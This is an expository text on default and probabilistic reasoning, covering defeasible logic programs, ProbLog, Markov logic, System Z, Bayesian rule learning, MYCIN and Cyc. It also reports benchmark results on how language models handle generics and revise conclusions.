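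### Reading a program that has exceptions

A strict rule can be checked on its own, because whether "every finger structure is a hand part" is right doesn't depend on what else a terminology contains. So a person could read the six statements behind SNOMED CT's finger error and ignore the rest.

To check the rule "fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X)", a reader has to find every rule that concludes "ab0", and every rule on which those depend, and confirm that "ab0" can't be derived for X. A defeasible theory requires similar work, because the reader has to check every rule for the opposite conclusion. An explanation of why a system reached a conclusion therefore has to include both the rules that support it and the absence of a successful objection anywhere else in the program.

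An exception to one rule doesn't make its conclusion false, because another rule may still lead to it. In the program with super penguins, a super penguin is a penguin and so counts as abnormal under "ab1", yet it flies by the third line. FOLD learned a program with the same feature from a data set of Canadian labour settlements. Under one rule, a contract is good if wages rise by more than 2 in the first year, unless it lacks a pension or help with long-term disability. A contract without a pension can still be good, because under another rule any contract with more than 11 holidays is good, and that rule has no exceptions.

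Whether a system accepts a claim may depend on a rule many steps away. Tachmazidis and colleagues describe a chain of claims in which each claim is typically true, but the truth of the next claim counts against it, and no rule has priority. If claim 1 would count against claim 0 but nothing supports claim 1, the system accepts claim 0. Adding a rule that claim 1 is typically true makes claim 0 undecided. Adding rules that claim 2 is typically true and counts against claim 1 makes claim 1 undecided. Claim 1 then no longer blocks claim 0, so the system accepts claim 0 again. The status of claim 0 therefore depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even, and a pair of rules at the far end of the chain can reverse that status even though neither rule refers to claim 0.

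They gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, a five-level version of this puzzle, and it made errors in all four variants. When the priorities were stated, it reached the right answer in two of four. But it was right in all four variants of a different test with conflicting rules, in which each rule had its exception and the winning side written next to it. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that the layout of the rules may matter to a reader as much as their number.

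An inspector also has to check the data. If the data list polly as a bird but omit that it is a penguin, the program derives that polly flies, because "not ab0(X)" holds whenever the program fails to derive the exception. A missing record can therefore produce a false conclusion even if every rule is true, whereas in a monotonic logic it can only cause a conclusion to be missed.

Computers can do much of this better than people can. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute all the conclusions of a defeasible theory without variables in time proportional to the size of the theory. Such a program can also list every objection it checked and why each one failed. Answer set programs are harder because deciding whether one has any answer set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

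In return for this cost, an author can add an exception without touching the rule. If somebody notices that ostriches do not fly either, one line is enough:

```
ab0(X) :- ostrich(X).
```

The rule about birds stays the same. With strict rules, the author would have to rewrite it as "birds that are not penguins and not ostriches fly", and the system would have to prove that each bird was neither before concluding that it flies. Nobody could finish the list of exceptions, since birds can also be newly hatched, caged or dead. Shakerin mentions a related benefit of learning rules of any kind, that people can extend the background knowledge without relearning the whole model.

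The same convenience makes mistakes easy. If the author types "ab0(X) :- bird(X)" instead, the program no longer concludes that any bird flies, even though the default is unchanged and still looks sensible.

### How language models handle defaults

Language models work with defaults stated in ordinary English. A model might misread the rule, fail to withdraw a conclusion when an exception comes up, or apply the exception to too many or too few cases.

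Kirkpatrick and Sterken mainly tested the rule. Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics. Generics allow exceptions, but they are not statements about majorities. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only some ducks do, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are. Probability, the main rival way of handling exceptions, therefore does not translate generics directly. The study tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 examples of each pattern in ordinary words and 20 in invented ones such as "zarpies". Each yes-or-no question asked whether one could defeasibly infer some conclusion.

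On the 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial, the best models included Claude 3 Opus (96.5%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (96.0%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (93.5%). Seven of the 28 models scored near 50%, the level of random guessing, and three versions of Code Llama scored far below it. The models averaged 87% on one of the easier tasks, withdrawing a conclusion that the premises explicitly denied.

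The researchers then changed the question to whether the conclusion *deductively* follows. From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it doesn't, because Chuck might be an exception. From "all cats are cute", it does. On this simplest pattern, the models wrongly accepted the deduction from the generic about 75% of the time, and they correctly accepted it from the version with "all" about 75% of the time. On average, then, the word "all" made no difference to their answers. Three other patterns without a stated exception gave similar though less extreme results. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either treat generics as universal statements or fail to distinguish defeasible from deductive inference, though some of them may simply lean towards "yes". (The remaining patterns are harder to interpret, since adding "all" to a premise set that already mentions an exception makes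 the premises contradictory.)

Asking models to reason step by step made this worse in many cases. Models that had scored above 75% lost 11 points on average, and Llama 2 Chat 70B lost more than 41, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, and that Frank does not drink nectar. In its written reasoning, it treated Frank as a counterexample that weakened the general rule and did not infer that Henry drinks nectar.

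Those models are now old, and each question presented all its information at once. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested revision more directly by revealing facts one at a time. It put 18,390 questions in 900 generated conversations to nine models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and open models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The conversations used invented words so that models could not rely on what they remembered about real things such as penguins. After each new fact, the model had to say whether a conclusion still held, answering yes, no or unknown. In the conversations about chains of defaults, it also had to say whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. A program worked out the correct answers by letting specific information override general information and answering "unknown" when neither side was more specific.

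Most models accepted supporting facts far more reliably than they gave up a conclusion. When GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" in a chain of defaults and a new fact then defeated the conclusion, it revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer for only 20.3% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The models apparently understood that these facts weakened the conclusion, but usually failed to revise their answers correctly.

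Some of this may come from the marking. The expected answer after a defeat is "no", but blocking a default does not prove the opposite, so "unknown" would sometimes be defensible. However, Sadhu and colleagues report that several models still answered "yes" after labelling the fact as weakening, which is wrong by either standard. The models' labels also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first, Gemma 4 31B's rate of correct "weakening" labels fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. A correct label may therefore result partly from having just answered the other question.

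Extended reasoning had hurt many of the older models, but it helped here. Without it, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, and extended reasoning reduced that gap to about 1 point. Reasoning models do not always avoid the gap, though. GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points on chains of defaults and almost none on hierarchies of kinds.

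Those hierarchies test whether a model changes only the conclusions that a new fact affects. If the fact concerns one branch of a family tree of kinds, conclusions about a neighbouring branch should stay the same. On the easier trees, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of such irrelevant facts, whereas GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so after fewer than 1%. A model that rarely revises its answers would also score low on this measure. That cannot fully explain GPT-5.1's result, because its tendency not to revise was much weaker in the hierarchies, with a gap of 25 points instead of 94.

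In these conversations the exceptions were given, and the model only had to apply them. In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) tested whether models could write exceptions themselves, using theories built from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. They gave six models from 2026 a defeasible theory with a piece missing. In 150 tasks the model had to supply a fact, in another 150 a rule, and in 36 an exception that would withdraw one challenged prediction. A program then recomputed everything that followed from the edited theory, and accepted an exception only if the challenged prediction disappeared and all the other predictions remained.

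GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks with each of two prompt styles. The other four models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, produced 1,054 failures between them, but most had little to do with reasoning. In 652 cases the answer broke the required format, and in 366 the model reached its output length limit. Only 36 were valid answers that missed the target. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one prompt style and all 336 with the other.

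These scores reveal almost nothing about scope, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can pass by exempting the one case that caused the trouble. A simple symbolic procedure also solves all 336 tasks. To see the problem, take a program in which tweety, et and two penguins, polly and percy, are all predicted to fly, and suppose that somebody observes that polly does not. By the acceptance rules in the paper, three possible exceptions would fare as follows:

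| Exception added | Predictions withdrawn | Released test | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ab0(polly).` | polly | accepts | rejects |
| `ab0(X) :- penguin(X).` | polly, percy | rejects | accepts |
| `ab0(X) :- bird(X).` | all four | rejects | rejects |

The released test requires a revision to keep every prediction except the challenged one. It therefore rejects the sensible exception for penguins whenever the theory contains a second penguin, and accepts the exception that mentions only polly. It does catch exceptions that are too broad. When the researchers inserted an over-general exception into the 36 revision tasks, it withdrew the challenged prediction every time but also removed other predictions in 34 tasks, and the checker rejected all 34. None of the valid exceptions that the six models wrote removed other predictions.

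The proposed test specifies which predictions an exception should remove, such as those about polly and percy, and an exception passes only if it removes exactly those predictions. Cooper and colleagues have not yet run the test on any model, so it is unknown whether a model that solves all 336 released tasks would choose "penguin" over "polly".

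## Rules that hold with a probability

The default rule "birds fly" allows exceptions but doesn't indicate how common they are. A weighted rule includes a number for how strongly or how often it holds. That number can mean at least three things, so anyone checking the rule has to know which one applies.

Suppose the rule "swans are white" has 0.9 beside it. The number could be a frequency, meaning that 90% of swans are white, or a degree of belief, such as the author being 90% sure that *all* swans are white. The probability that ten swans picked at random are all white is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, on the frequency reading and at least 0.9 on the belief reading. Counting swans tests the frequency. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but it doesn't show that 0.9 was the wrong degree of belief. Testing that would require collecting many claims of which the author was 90%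 sure and checking whether about 90% of them are true.

The number can also be a degree of membership in a vague concept. A cream-coloured swan might count as white to degree 0.9 even when its exact colour is known. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, calculates with such degrees. It usually gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, so this swan is "white and not white" to degree 0.1. The probability of a contradiction is always 0, so reading membership degrees as probabilities gives wrong answers.

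The numbers in some systems don't fit any of these readings neatly. The rules of MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, have "certainty factors". The possibilistic rules in *П-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) have two parameters, one for the certainty of the rule and one for the certainty of its converse.

### Probabilistic logic programs

ProbLog is a language that adds probabilities to logic programs. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, explain how it assigns a probability to a conclusion. Only facts carry probabilities, so an author who wants an uncertain rule adds a fact that works as a switch:

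```
0.6::r1.
0.5::r2.
bird(tweety).
winged(tweety).
flies(X) :- bird(X), r1.
flies(X) :- winged(X), r2.
```

Each switch is on with the stated probability, independently of the other. Every combination of settings gives an ordinary logic program, in which Tweety either flies or doesn't:

| r1 | r2 | Probability | Tweety flies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | yes |
| on | off | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | yes |
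| off | on | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | yes |
| off | off | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | no |

The probability that Tweety flies is the sum of the probabilities in the rows with "yes", which is 0.8. A quicker method is to subtract the probability that both rules fail from 1, which gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

In this program all birds share the switch r1, so the first rule makes either every bird fly or none. The probability then corresponds to a degree of belief in a law. Writing `0.6::r1(X) :- bird(X)` and using r1(X) in the rule gives each bird its own switch, and the probability then works like a frequency. Both versions give the same probability that Tweety flies, but they give different probabilities that a whole flock does.

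A reader can therefore tell what each number means. Here, 0.6 is the probability that this one rule makes a bird fly. The overall probability that a bird flies can be higher, because other rules may also make it fly. The result also depends on the switches being independent. If "bird" and "winged" draw on the same evidence, the true probability could be anything from 0.6 to 1. Writing a line twice changes nothing in ordinary logic, but *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) treats a program that lists a probabilistic fact twice as a different program. Two independent copies of a fact with probability 0.6 make it true with probability 0.84.

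Probabilistic conclusions, like default ones, can weaken when new information arrives. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. A neighbour, John, hears the alarm with probability 0.7 and then calls. The probability that John calls is 0.196, and the probability that he calls and there was a burglary is 0.07. Once John calls, the probability of a burglary therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.07/0.196, or about 0.36. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, that probability falls back to 0.1 without anyone having to write an exception for earthquakes, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm anyway.

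ProbLog also allows exceptions such as "not ab(X)", as long as every setting of the switches makes each statement either true or false. This condition excludes the program "p if not q, q if not p", which has two answer sets.

### Markov logic

Markov logic also attaches numbers to rules, but nobody can read them one at a time as probabilities. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, start from the observation that in ordinary logic a possible world that breaks a single rule is impossible. In Markov logic it is only less probable. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of rule *i* and *n*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of cases in world *x* for which the rule is true, then

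$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1.

Take one animal and the rule "if it is a bird, it flies" with weight 1.5. There are four possible worlds. Three of them satisfy the rule (the rule is true of anything that isn't a bird), and each gets a score of e^1.5, or about 4.48. The world with a flightless bird gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 14.45, which gives several probabilities that somebody might confuse with the weight:

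- The animal flies, given that it is a bird, with probability 4.48/5.48, or about 0.82.
- The rule is true with probability 13.45/14.45, or about 0.93.
- The animal is a bird with probability 5.48/14.45, or about 0.38. Without the rule this would be 0.5, so a rule about what birds do has made birds rarer.

If we add the rule "if it has wings, it flies", also with weight 1.5, the probability that a bird flies rises from 0.82 to 0.88, although the bird rule's weight has not changed and we don't know whether this animal has wings.

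Richardson and Domingos describe a weight as the log odds between a world where the rule is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal". When rules share a term such as "flies", other things usually can't stay equal, because making one rule false can change whether another is true. But the probabilities of all the rules together determine all the weights, so they advise people who write rules to state how often each rule should hold and let a program find weights that fit. A Bayesian network, another common kind of probability model, avoids the problem because its parameters are probabilities, but the dependencies between its variables can't form a cycle.

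Markov logic lets people combine rules that contradict each other. Richardson and Domingos asked four members of a university department to write down rules about it, such as "students are not professors" and "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor". The combined set of 96 formulas was inconsistent, so in ordinary logic every statement would follow from it. In Markov logic, a contradiction only means that every possible world breaks some rule, and the worlds with the highest total weight of satisfied rules are the most probable. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* describes a related language that attaches weights to the rules of answer set programs and includes ProbLog as a special case.

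### Why a default is not a high probability

Generics such as "ducks lay eggs" are evidence against reading "birds fly" as shorthand for "a bird flies with probability 0.9 or so". Generics and probability statements also work differently in arguments.

Rules that hold only with a probability cannot always be chained, because a percentage that is right for a whole group can be completely wrong for some part of it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 birds fly and that 40 of the other 100 are penguins. All penguins are birds and 90% of birds fly, but no penguin flies. A chain is safe if its last step is strict, meaning that it has no exceptions. If 90% of the animals in a zoo are birds and every bird hatched from an egg, then at least 90% of the animals hatched from eggs.

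A system of defaults does chain rules, so it concludes that a penguin flies unless it has an exception for penguins. A probability calculation can't give an answer for penguins from the two percentages alone, since they are consistent with anything from 0% to 100%. A default is a policy about what to assume when information is missing, which a frequency in a population doesn't provide.

Defaults and probabilities also differ in how conclusions combine. A default system that accepts two conclusions also accepts that both are true, and reasons from there. But if ten independent conclusions each have probability 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. For fifty, it is about 0.08. If the conclusions are not independent, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. So a system can have good grounds for every item in a long record even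 though the record almost certainly contains an error.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg turned this into a paradox in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999, so it seems reasonable to accept that it loses. The same holds for every other ticket. Anyone who accepts all of these statements, and whatever follows from them together, has to accept that every ticket loses, even though they know that one wins.

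Three principles lead to the contradiction: accept whatever is probable enough, accept the conjunction of things you accept, and never accept a contradiction. Kyburg gave up the second. A system that keeps the probabilities and never "accepts" anything gives up the first. A system using default logic would have a default for each ticket ("this ticket loses, unless that is inconsistent with what is known") and end up with 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. A cautious system would then not conclude that any particular ticket loses. This avoids the contradiction but discards the useful knowledge that any given ticket is a bad buy.

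### Adams and Pearl

The philosopher Ernest Adams joined the two treatments. On his account, a conclusion follows from a set of rules if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we want by making the probabilities of the rules close enough to 1.

Chaining fails this test, since nearly all birds can fly and all penguins are birds, yet no penguin can fly. Conjunction passes because if each of ten conclusions has probability at least 1 − δ, all ten are true with probability at least 1 − 10δ, which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. The lottery doesn't cause a contradiction because the probabilities of its premises can't all approach 1 together. With exactly one winner, the 1,000 probabilities of losing add up to 999, so they can't all be above 0.999. In Adams's logic, "each ticket typically loses" and "one ticket wins" are therefore incompatible. However, his logic covers only near-certain rules,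 which excludes a rule that holds 95% of the time.

Adams's logic is also very cautious. From "birds fly" it does not follow that red birds fly, because red birds could be a rare exception. Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) adds the assumption that things are as normal as the rules allow. It sorts the rules into levels:

1. Find every rule that some possible situation can satisfy, condition and conclusion both, without breaking any other rule. Put these rules in level 0.
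2. Set them aside and repeat the search among the remaining rules to get level 1, and so on.

*Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) applies this to four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. An ordinary sparrow satisfies both rules about birds without breaking any of the four, so those two are in level 0. No penguin can satisfy the two penguin rules without breaking "birds fly", so the penguin rules are in level 1. The procedure thus gives the penguin rules priority without anyone having to write "r3 > r2", as in a defeasible theory.

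A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0. Otherwise its rank is one more than the highest level of any rule it breaks:

| Situation | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow with wings that flies | none | 0 |
| A penguin (a bird) with wings that does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| A penguin (a bird) without wings that does not fly | birds fly; birds have wings | 1 |
| A penguin (a bird) with wings that flies | penguins do not fly | 2 |

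To decide whether penguins fly, System Z compares the lowest rank of penguins that fly with the lowest rank of those that don't. Penguins that don't fly can have rank 1, while those that fly have at least rank 2, so it concludes that penguins don't fly. It concludes that red birds fly because a red bird that flies has rank 0 and one that doesn't has rank 1. Ranks connect with Adams's idea if we treat a situation of rank *k* as having a probability of about ε^*k* for some tiny ε, so each extra rank makes a situation far less likely.

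The table also shows a weakness of System Z. Penguins with wings and penguins without them both have rank 1, so the system draws no conclusion about whether penguins have wings. Because penguins are exceptional in one respect, they inherit none of the other properties of typical birds. Researchers call this the drowning problem. Giving defaults integer strengths, as in a later version called System Z+, doesn't solve it, according to *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013), which proposes extra comparisons between situations. *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* extends System Z to rules with probabilities, such as "between 90% and 95% of birds fly" and "at most 5% of penguins fly". The extended system correctly prefers the more specific rule, but penguins still don't inherit the other properties of typical birds.

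In System W, from *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020), it does follow that penguins usually have wings. System W compares situations by which rules they break, instead of only by the highest level of a broken rule. A wingless penguin breaks every rule that a winged one breaks and one more, so it counts as less normal. The same four lines therefore lead to different conclusions in System Z and System W, just as the Nixon rules did in default logic and defeasible theories.

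### Learning a distribution over rules

In all of these systems, somebody has already chosen the rules. A learner who has only examples may be unsure which rule is right, and can also use probability to express how strongly they believe that a whole rule defines a concept.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built a model of how people learn concepts in this way, which they call Rational Rules. One of their test cases comes from a classic psychology experiment with objects that have four yes-or-no features, written here as four digits:

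```
Members:      0001  0101  0100  0010  1000
Non-members:  0011  1001  1110  1111
```

The short rule "the first digit is 0" gets seven of the nine right and fails on 1000 and 0011. The longer rule "the first and third digits are 0, or the second and fourth digits are 0" gets all nine right. The model compares the two using Bayes' theorem, by which a rule's probability given the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the examples under that rule.

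The prior comes from a grammar that builds rules by a series of random choices. Each extra condition requires more choices and so lowers the probability. The short rule has a prior of about 3.5 × 10⁻³ and the longer one 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, a ratio of about 59,000 to 1. (The paper prints 1.7 × 10⁻³ for the short rule, which is half of what its own formula gives.)

The likelihood allows for some examples being flukes. A rule that gets *Q* examples wrong has a likelihood proportional to e^(−*bQ*), so a higher *b* penalizes errors more heavily. With *b* = 1, the short rule's two errors reduce its likelihood by a factor of only 7.4, and it remains far more probable than the longer rule. With *b* = 6, they reduce it by a factor of about 163,000, and the longer rule becomes more probable. Showing the learner the same examples six times has the same effect as raising *b* from 1 to 6, so the model moves from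 simple rules to more complicated ones as training continues.

To judge a new object, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. With *b* = 1, the four best rules are:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| third digit is 0 | 0.234 |
| first digit is 0 | 0.234 |
| fourth digit is 0 | 0.086 |
| second digit is 0 | 0.031 |

All of these except "first digit is 0" include the object 1000. Together they account for 0.351 of the four rules' total of 0.585, or 60%. The full calculation over all rules gives 61%, and people in a repeat of the experiment also put the object in the category 61% of the time. All four rules include 0000, which nobody saw in training. The model gives it a 95% chance of being in the category, and people put it there 82% of the time, more than any other new object.

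Each rule in the model is a strict definition that an object either meets or doesn't, but the judgments are graded because the learner is unsure which definition is correct. This weakens the argument from typicality against definitions. Tenenbaum had already argued, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, that generalising by rules and by similarity are both special cases of Bayesian learning.

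### How well the model fits people

For the 16 possible objects in this experiment, Rational Rules accounts for 98% of the variation in how often people chose the category. RULEX, an older model in which people learn a simple rule and then exceptions to it, does equally well but has up to nine adjustable parameters, compared with one for Rational Rules. Rational Rules also accounts for 85% of the variation in how many people gave each complete pattern of answers, compared with 86% for RULEX. It does less well on judgments early in training in another experiment (69%) and on objects whose features vary continuously (82%).

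Those experiments used few features and showed people at least half of the possible objects. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran a harder experiment, in which 47 students learned to recognise species of cartoon amoeba with seven features. After seeing three to six members and two non-members, the students classified all 128 possible amoebas. With fixed parameters, the model did better than chance on 85% of the runs. With parameters fitted to each run, its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in how often people answered "yes". The 97% was calculated after grouping answers by the model's prediction, so the model could still be wrong about many individual answers. For example, when it predicted "yes" with probability 0.7, people said "yes" about 70% of the time.

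A model's match to people's answers is also weaker evidence about how each person thinks. Goodman and colleagues favour the idea that each person holds only one or a few rules, drawn at random in proportion to their probability. A large group of such people would give the same average answers as people who each kept track of every rule. Some individual results suggest single rules. One student's answers agreed with a one-feature rule on 97% of the 128 amoebas, although that rule misclassified one of the five training examples and another one-feature rule classified all five correctly.

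### What is left to inspect

A system like Rational Rules would consist of infinitely many rules, each of them readable. With *b* = 1, the four best rules have about 59% of the total probability. With *b* = 6, the best rule has only 5.9% and the best four together about 12%, so someone who read those four would have seen little of what determines the system's answers. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that any output of such a learner can only summarize the distribution.

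It is doubtful that such a concept is explicit in the sense of having a written statement that changes the conclusions when edited. Deleting the best rule at *b* = 6 and rescaling the rest would move no judgment by more than about 6 percentage points. Editing the examples, the tolerance for errors or the grammar would have a larger effect. An inspector can read all three, but they describe how the system learns a concept, and the concept's content still has to be calculated.

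The list of features also matters because it determines which rules are short. Goodman and colleagues point out that replacing two measurements with their sum and difference can make simple rules complicated, and that the model's predictions then change.

For four yes-or-no features, an auditor can avoid the problem by calculating the probability for each of the 16 objects. The resulting table describes the system's judgments completely, but it gives the concept's extent without its intent. With 30 features, the auditor would need to do this for about a billion objects. It would be more practical to draw a handful of rules from the distribution and let the system answer only from those, which may be what people do. Every rule would then be readable, and deleting one would affect the system's judgments. Those judgments would be coarser, though, since five equally weighted rules allow only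 six degrees of confidence.

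## Whether a capable system can run on explicit concepts

The rules about penguins fit on a few lines. A system that used explicit concepts to treat patients or hold a conversation might need thousands or millions of lines. A person or a program would have to write them, and people would still have to be able to read them. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had readable rules for one small field. The Cyc project tried to write them for all of common sense.

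### MYCIN

MYCIN advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. According to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, it began with 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Rule 037 reads roughly as follows:

```
IF    the organism's identity is not certain
AND   it is gram-negative
AND   it is rod-shaped
AND   it is aerobic
THEN  it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae   (0.8)
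```

Gram-negative bacteria lose the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain. The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). MYCIN took the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and multiplied it by the rule's factor. If the doctor was sure of every condition except that the organism was aerobic, and gave that one 0.5, the conclusion got 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If another rule supported the same conclusion with 0.5, MYCIN combined the two as 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the developers first tried to treat these numbers as probabilities but gave that up.

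MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity, turned their conditions into new goals, and asked the doctor when it needed a fact. This made its questions easy to explain. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply and lists the conditions it has already established. A second WHY brings up the goal above that one. Typing HOW next to a condition shows where it came from, which may be another rule or the doctor's answer to an earlier question. The explanations were faithful because MYCIN built them from the same rules and records it used to reason.

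MYCIN also performed well in a blinded evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979. Eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis and accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. So a system can run on explicit concepts and match experts, at least on problems of this kind. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the project's book, describes such problems as narrow ones, in which the answers come from a fixed list (120 organisms in this case) and the vocabulary is small enough for people to finish writing the rules. The developers never tested MYCIN on hospital wards, and they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

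### The reasons that MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN's rules seemed ready-made for teaching, so William Clancey built a program that used them to tutor medical students. He soon found that students needed knowledge the rules did not contain. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN could print only the rule, not this reason. A doctor who knows the reason can see that a child with a deadly infection and no other treatment might be an exception, which is not clear from the rule alone.

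Other omissions were harder to notice. One rule applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the rule did not distinguish it from a medical finding. MYCIN checked whether an infection was meningitis before it checked whether it was bacterial, because a rule's author had listed the conditions in that order, but the system did not include the author's reason. When several rules were relevant to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. Its knowledge base also never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

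The certainty factors were unclear too. Clancey found that in rules about causes, they generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. A reader therefore can't tell whether 0.8 means that an infection is probable or that it would be dangerous to overlook.

Adding the reasons is difficult. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no natural end, and the one for tetracycline soon leads into chemical bonding. Clancey did write a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. But he doubted that MYCIN should diagnose by reasoning through that story, because doctors can't directly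 confirm many of its steps. Rules that are good for reaching a diagnosis may not be the ones that help people understand it.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. People entered the knowledge by hand in a formal language. It could be as basic as the fact that two citizens of the same country have the same head of state but different heads on their bodies, an example given in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

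Most of Cyc's statements are defaults, which can be overridden by a better argument for the opposite. Cyc also sorts its statements into contexts called microtheories. The statement "Dracula is a vampire" belongs in a context for Bram Stoker's novel, and "there are no vampires" belongs in one for the real world. Statements have to be consistent only within a context, and a narrow context can inherit statements from broader ones. This way, people can add to a huge knowledge base without checking every new line against all the others, but a reader has to know which contexts apply to a question.

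Supplying Cyc's knowledge took far more work than Lenat expected. In 1986 he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017, according to Cycorp, its developer, Cyc had about 25 million rules and facts and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. The two counts don't cover quite the same things. At ten seconds per statement, one person would need about 35 working years to read them all.

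Cyc can answer questions that take many steps and show each step, and Cycorp has sold it to companies and government agencies. But it has not become the human-like intelligence its developers wanted. Its knowledge base is proprietary, so outsiders can't measure what it does well. Tudor and colleagues add that Cyc relies on more than 1,100 separate reasoning programs, with further programs to choose among them. Someone who has read the relevant statements may therefore still not know which conclusions Cyc will reach in the time available. Cyc is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand, but it doesn't show what would happen if a program could write it instead.

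Lenat came to think that language models and Cyc could work together. In 2023, shortly before his death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a paper listing 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explanation, deduction and analogy. They argued that language models are fluent and broad but unreliable, and that a system like Cyc could check their statements, while the models could generate candidate rules for Cyc. Tudor and colleagues note that the combination was only an idea for the future.

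### Facts from a language model

Tudor and colleagues have built smaller systems along these lines with s(CASP), an open-source program that reasons with default rules. A language model turns a person's sentence into facts, s(CASP) applies the rules, and the language model puts the result back into English. One of their chatbots chooses a new topic with a rule like this:

```
related(A, B) :- movie(A), movie(B), acts_in(P, A), acts_in(P, B).
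```

If somebody mentions *Titanic*, the chatbot can move on to *Catch Me If You Can*, because Leonardo DiCaprio acts in both. Other programs that use s(CASP) plan household tasks in a simulated home, advise on heart failure and apply legal rules.

Many answer set solvers compute whole answer sets. But s(CASP) starts from a question and works backwards, as MYCIN did, so it returns only the part of an answer set that is relevant to the question. Its explanation is the record of that search. When it can't prove a conclusion, it gives a proof that the conclusion doesn't hold, so the reader doesn't have to search the whole program for exceptions.

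The evidence for these systems is thinner than the evidence for MYCIN. Tudor and colleagues compare s(CASP) with each ability on Lenat and Marcus's list and give an example for each, but the examples don't show how often the systems are right. Each application covers a single field, so none has solved the problem that made Cyc so expensive. The best models that Cooper and colleagues tested repaired every default theory they were given, which weakens Tudor and colleagues' argument that language models don't reason. The better argument for a separate reasoner is that people can check its steps.

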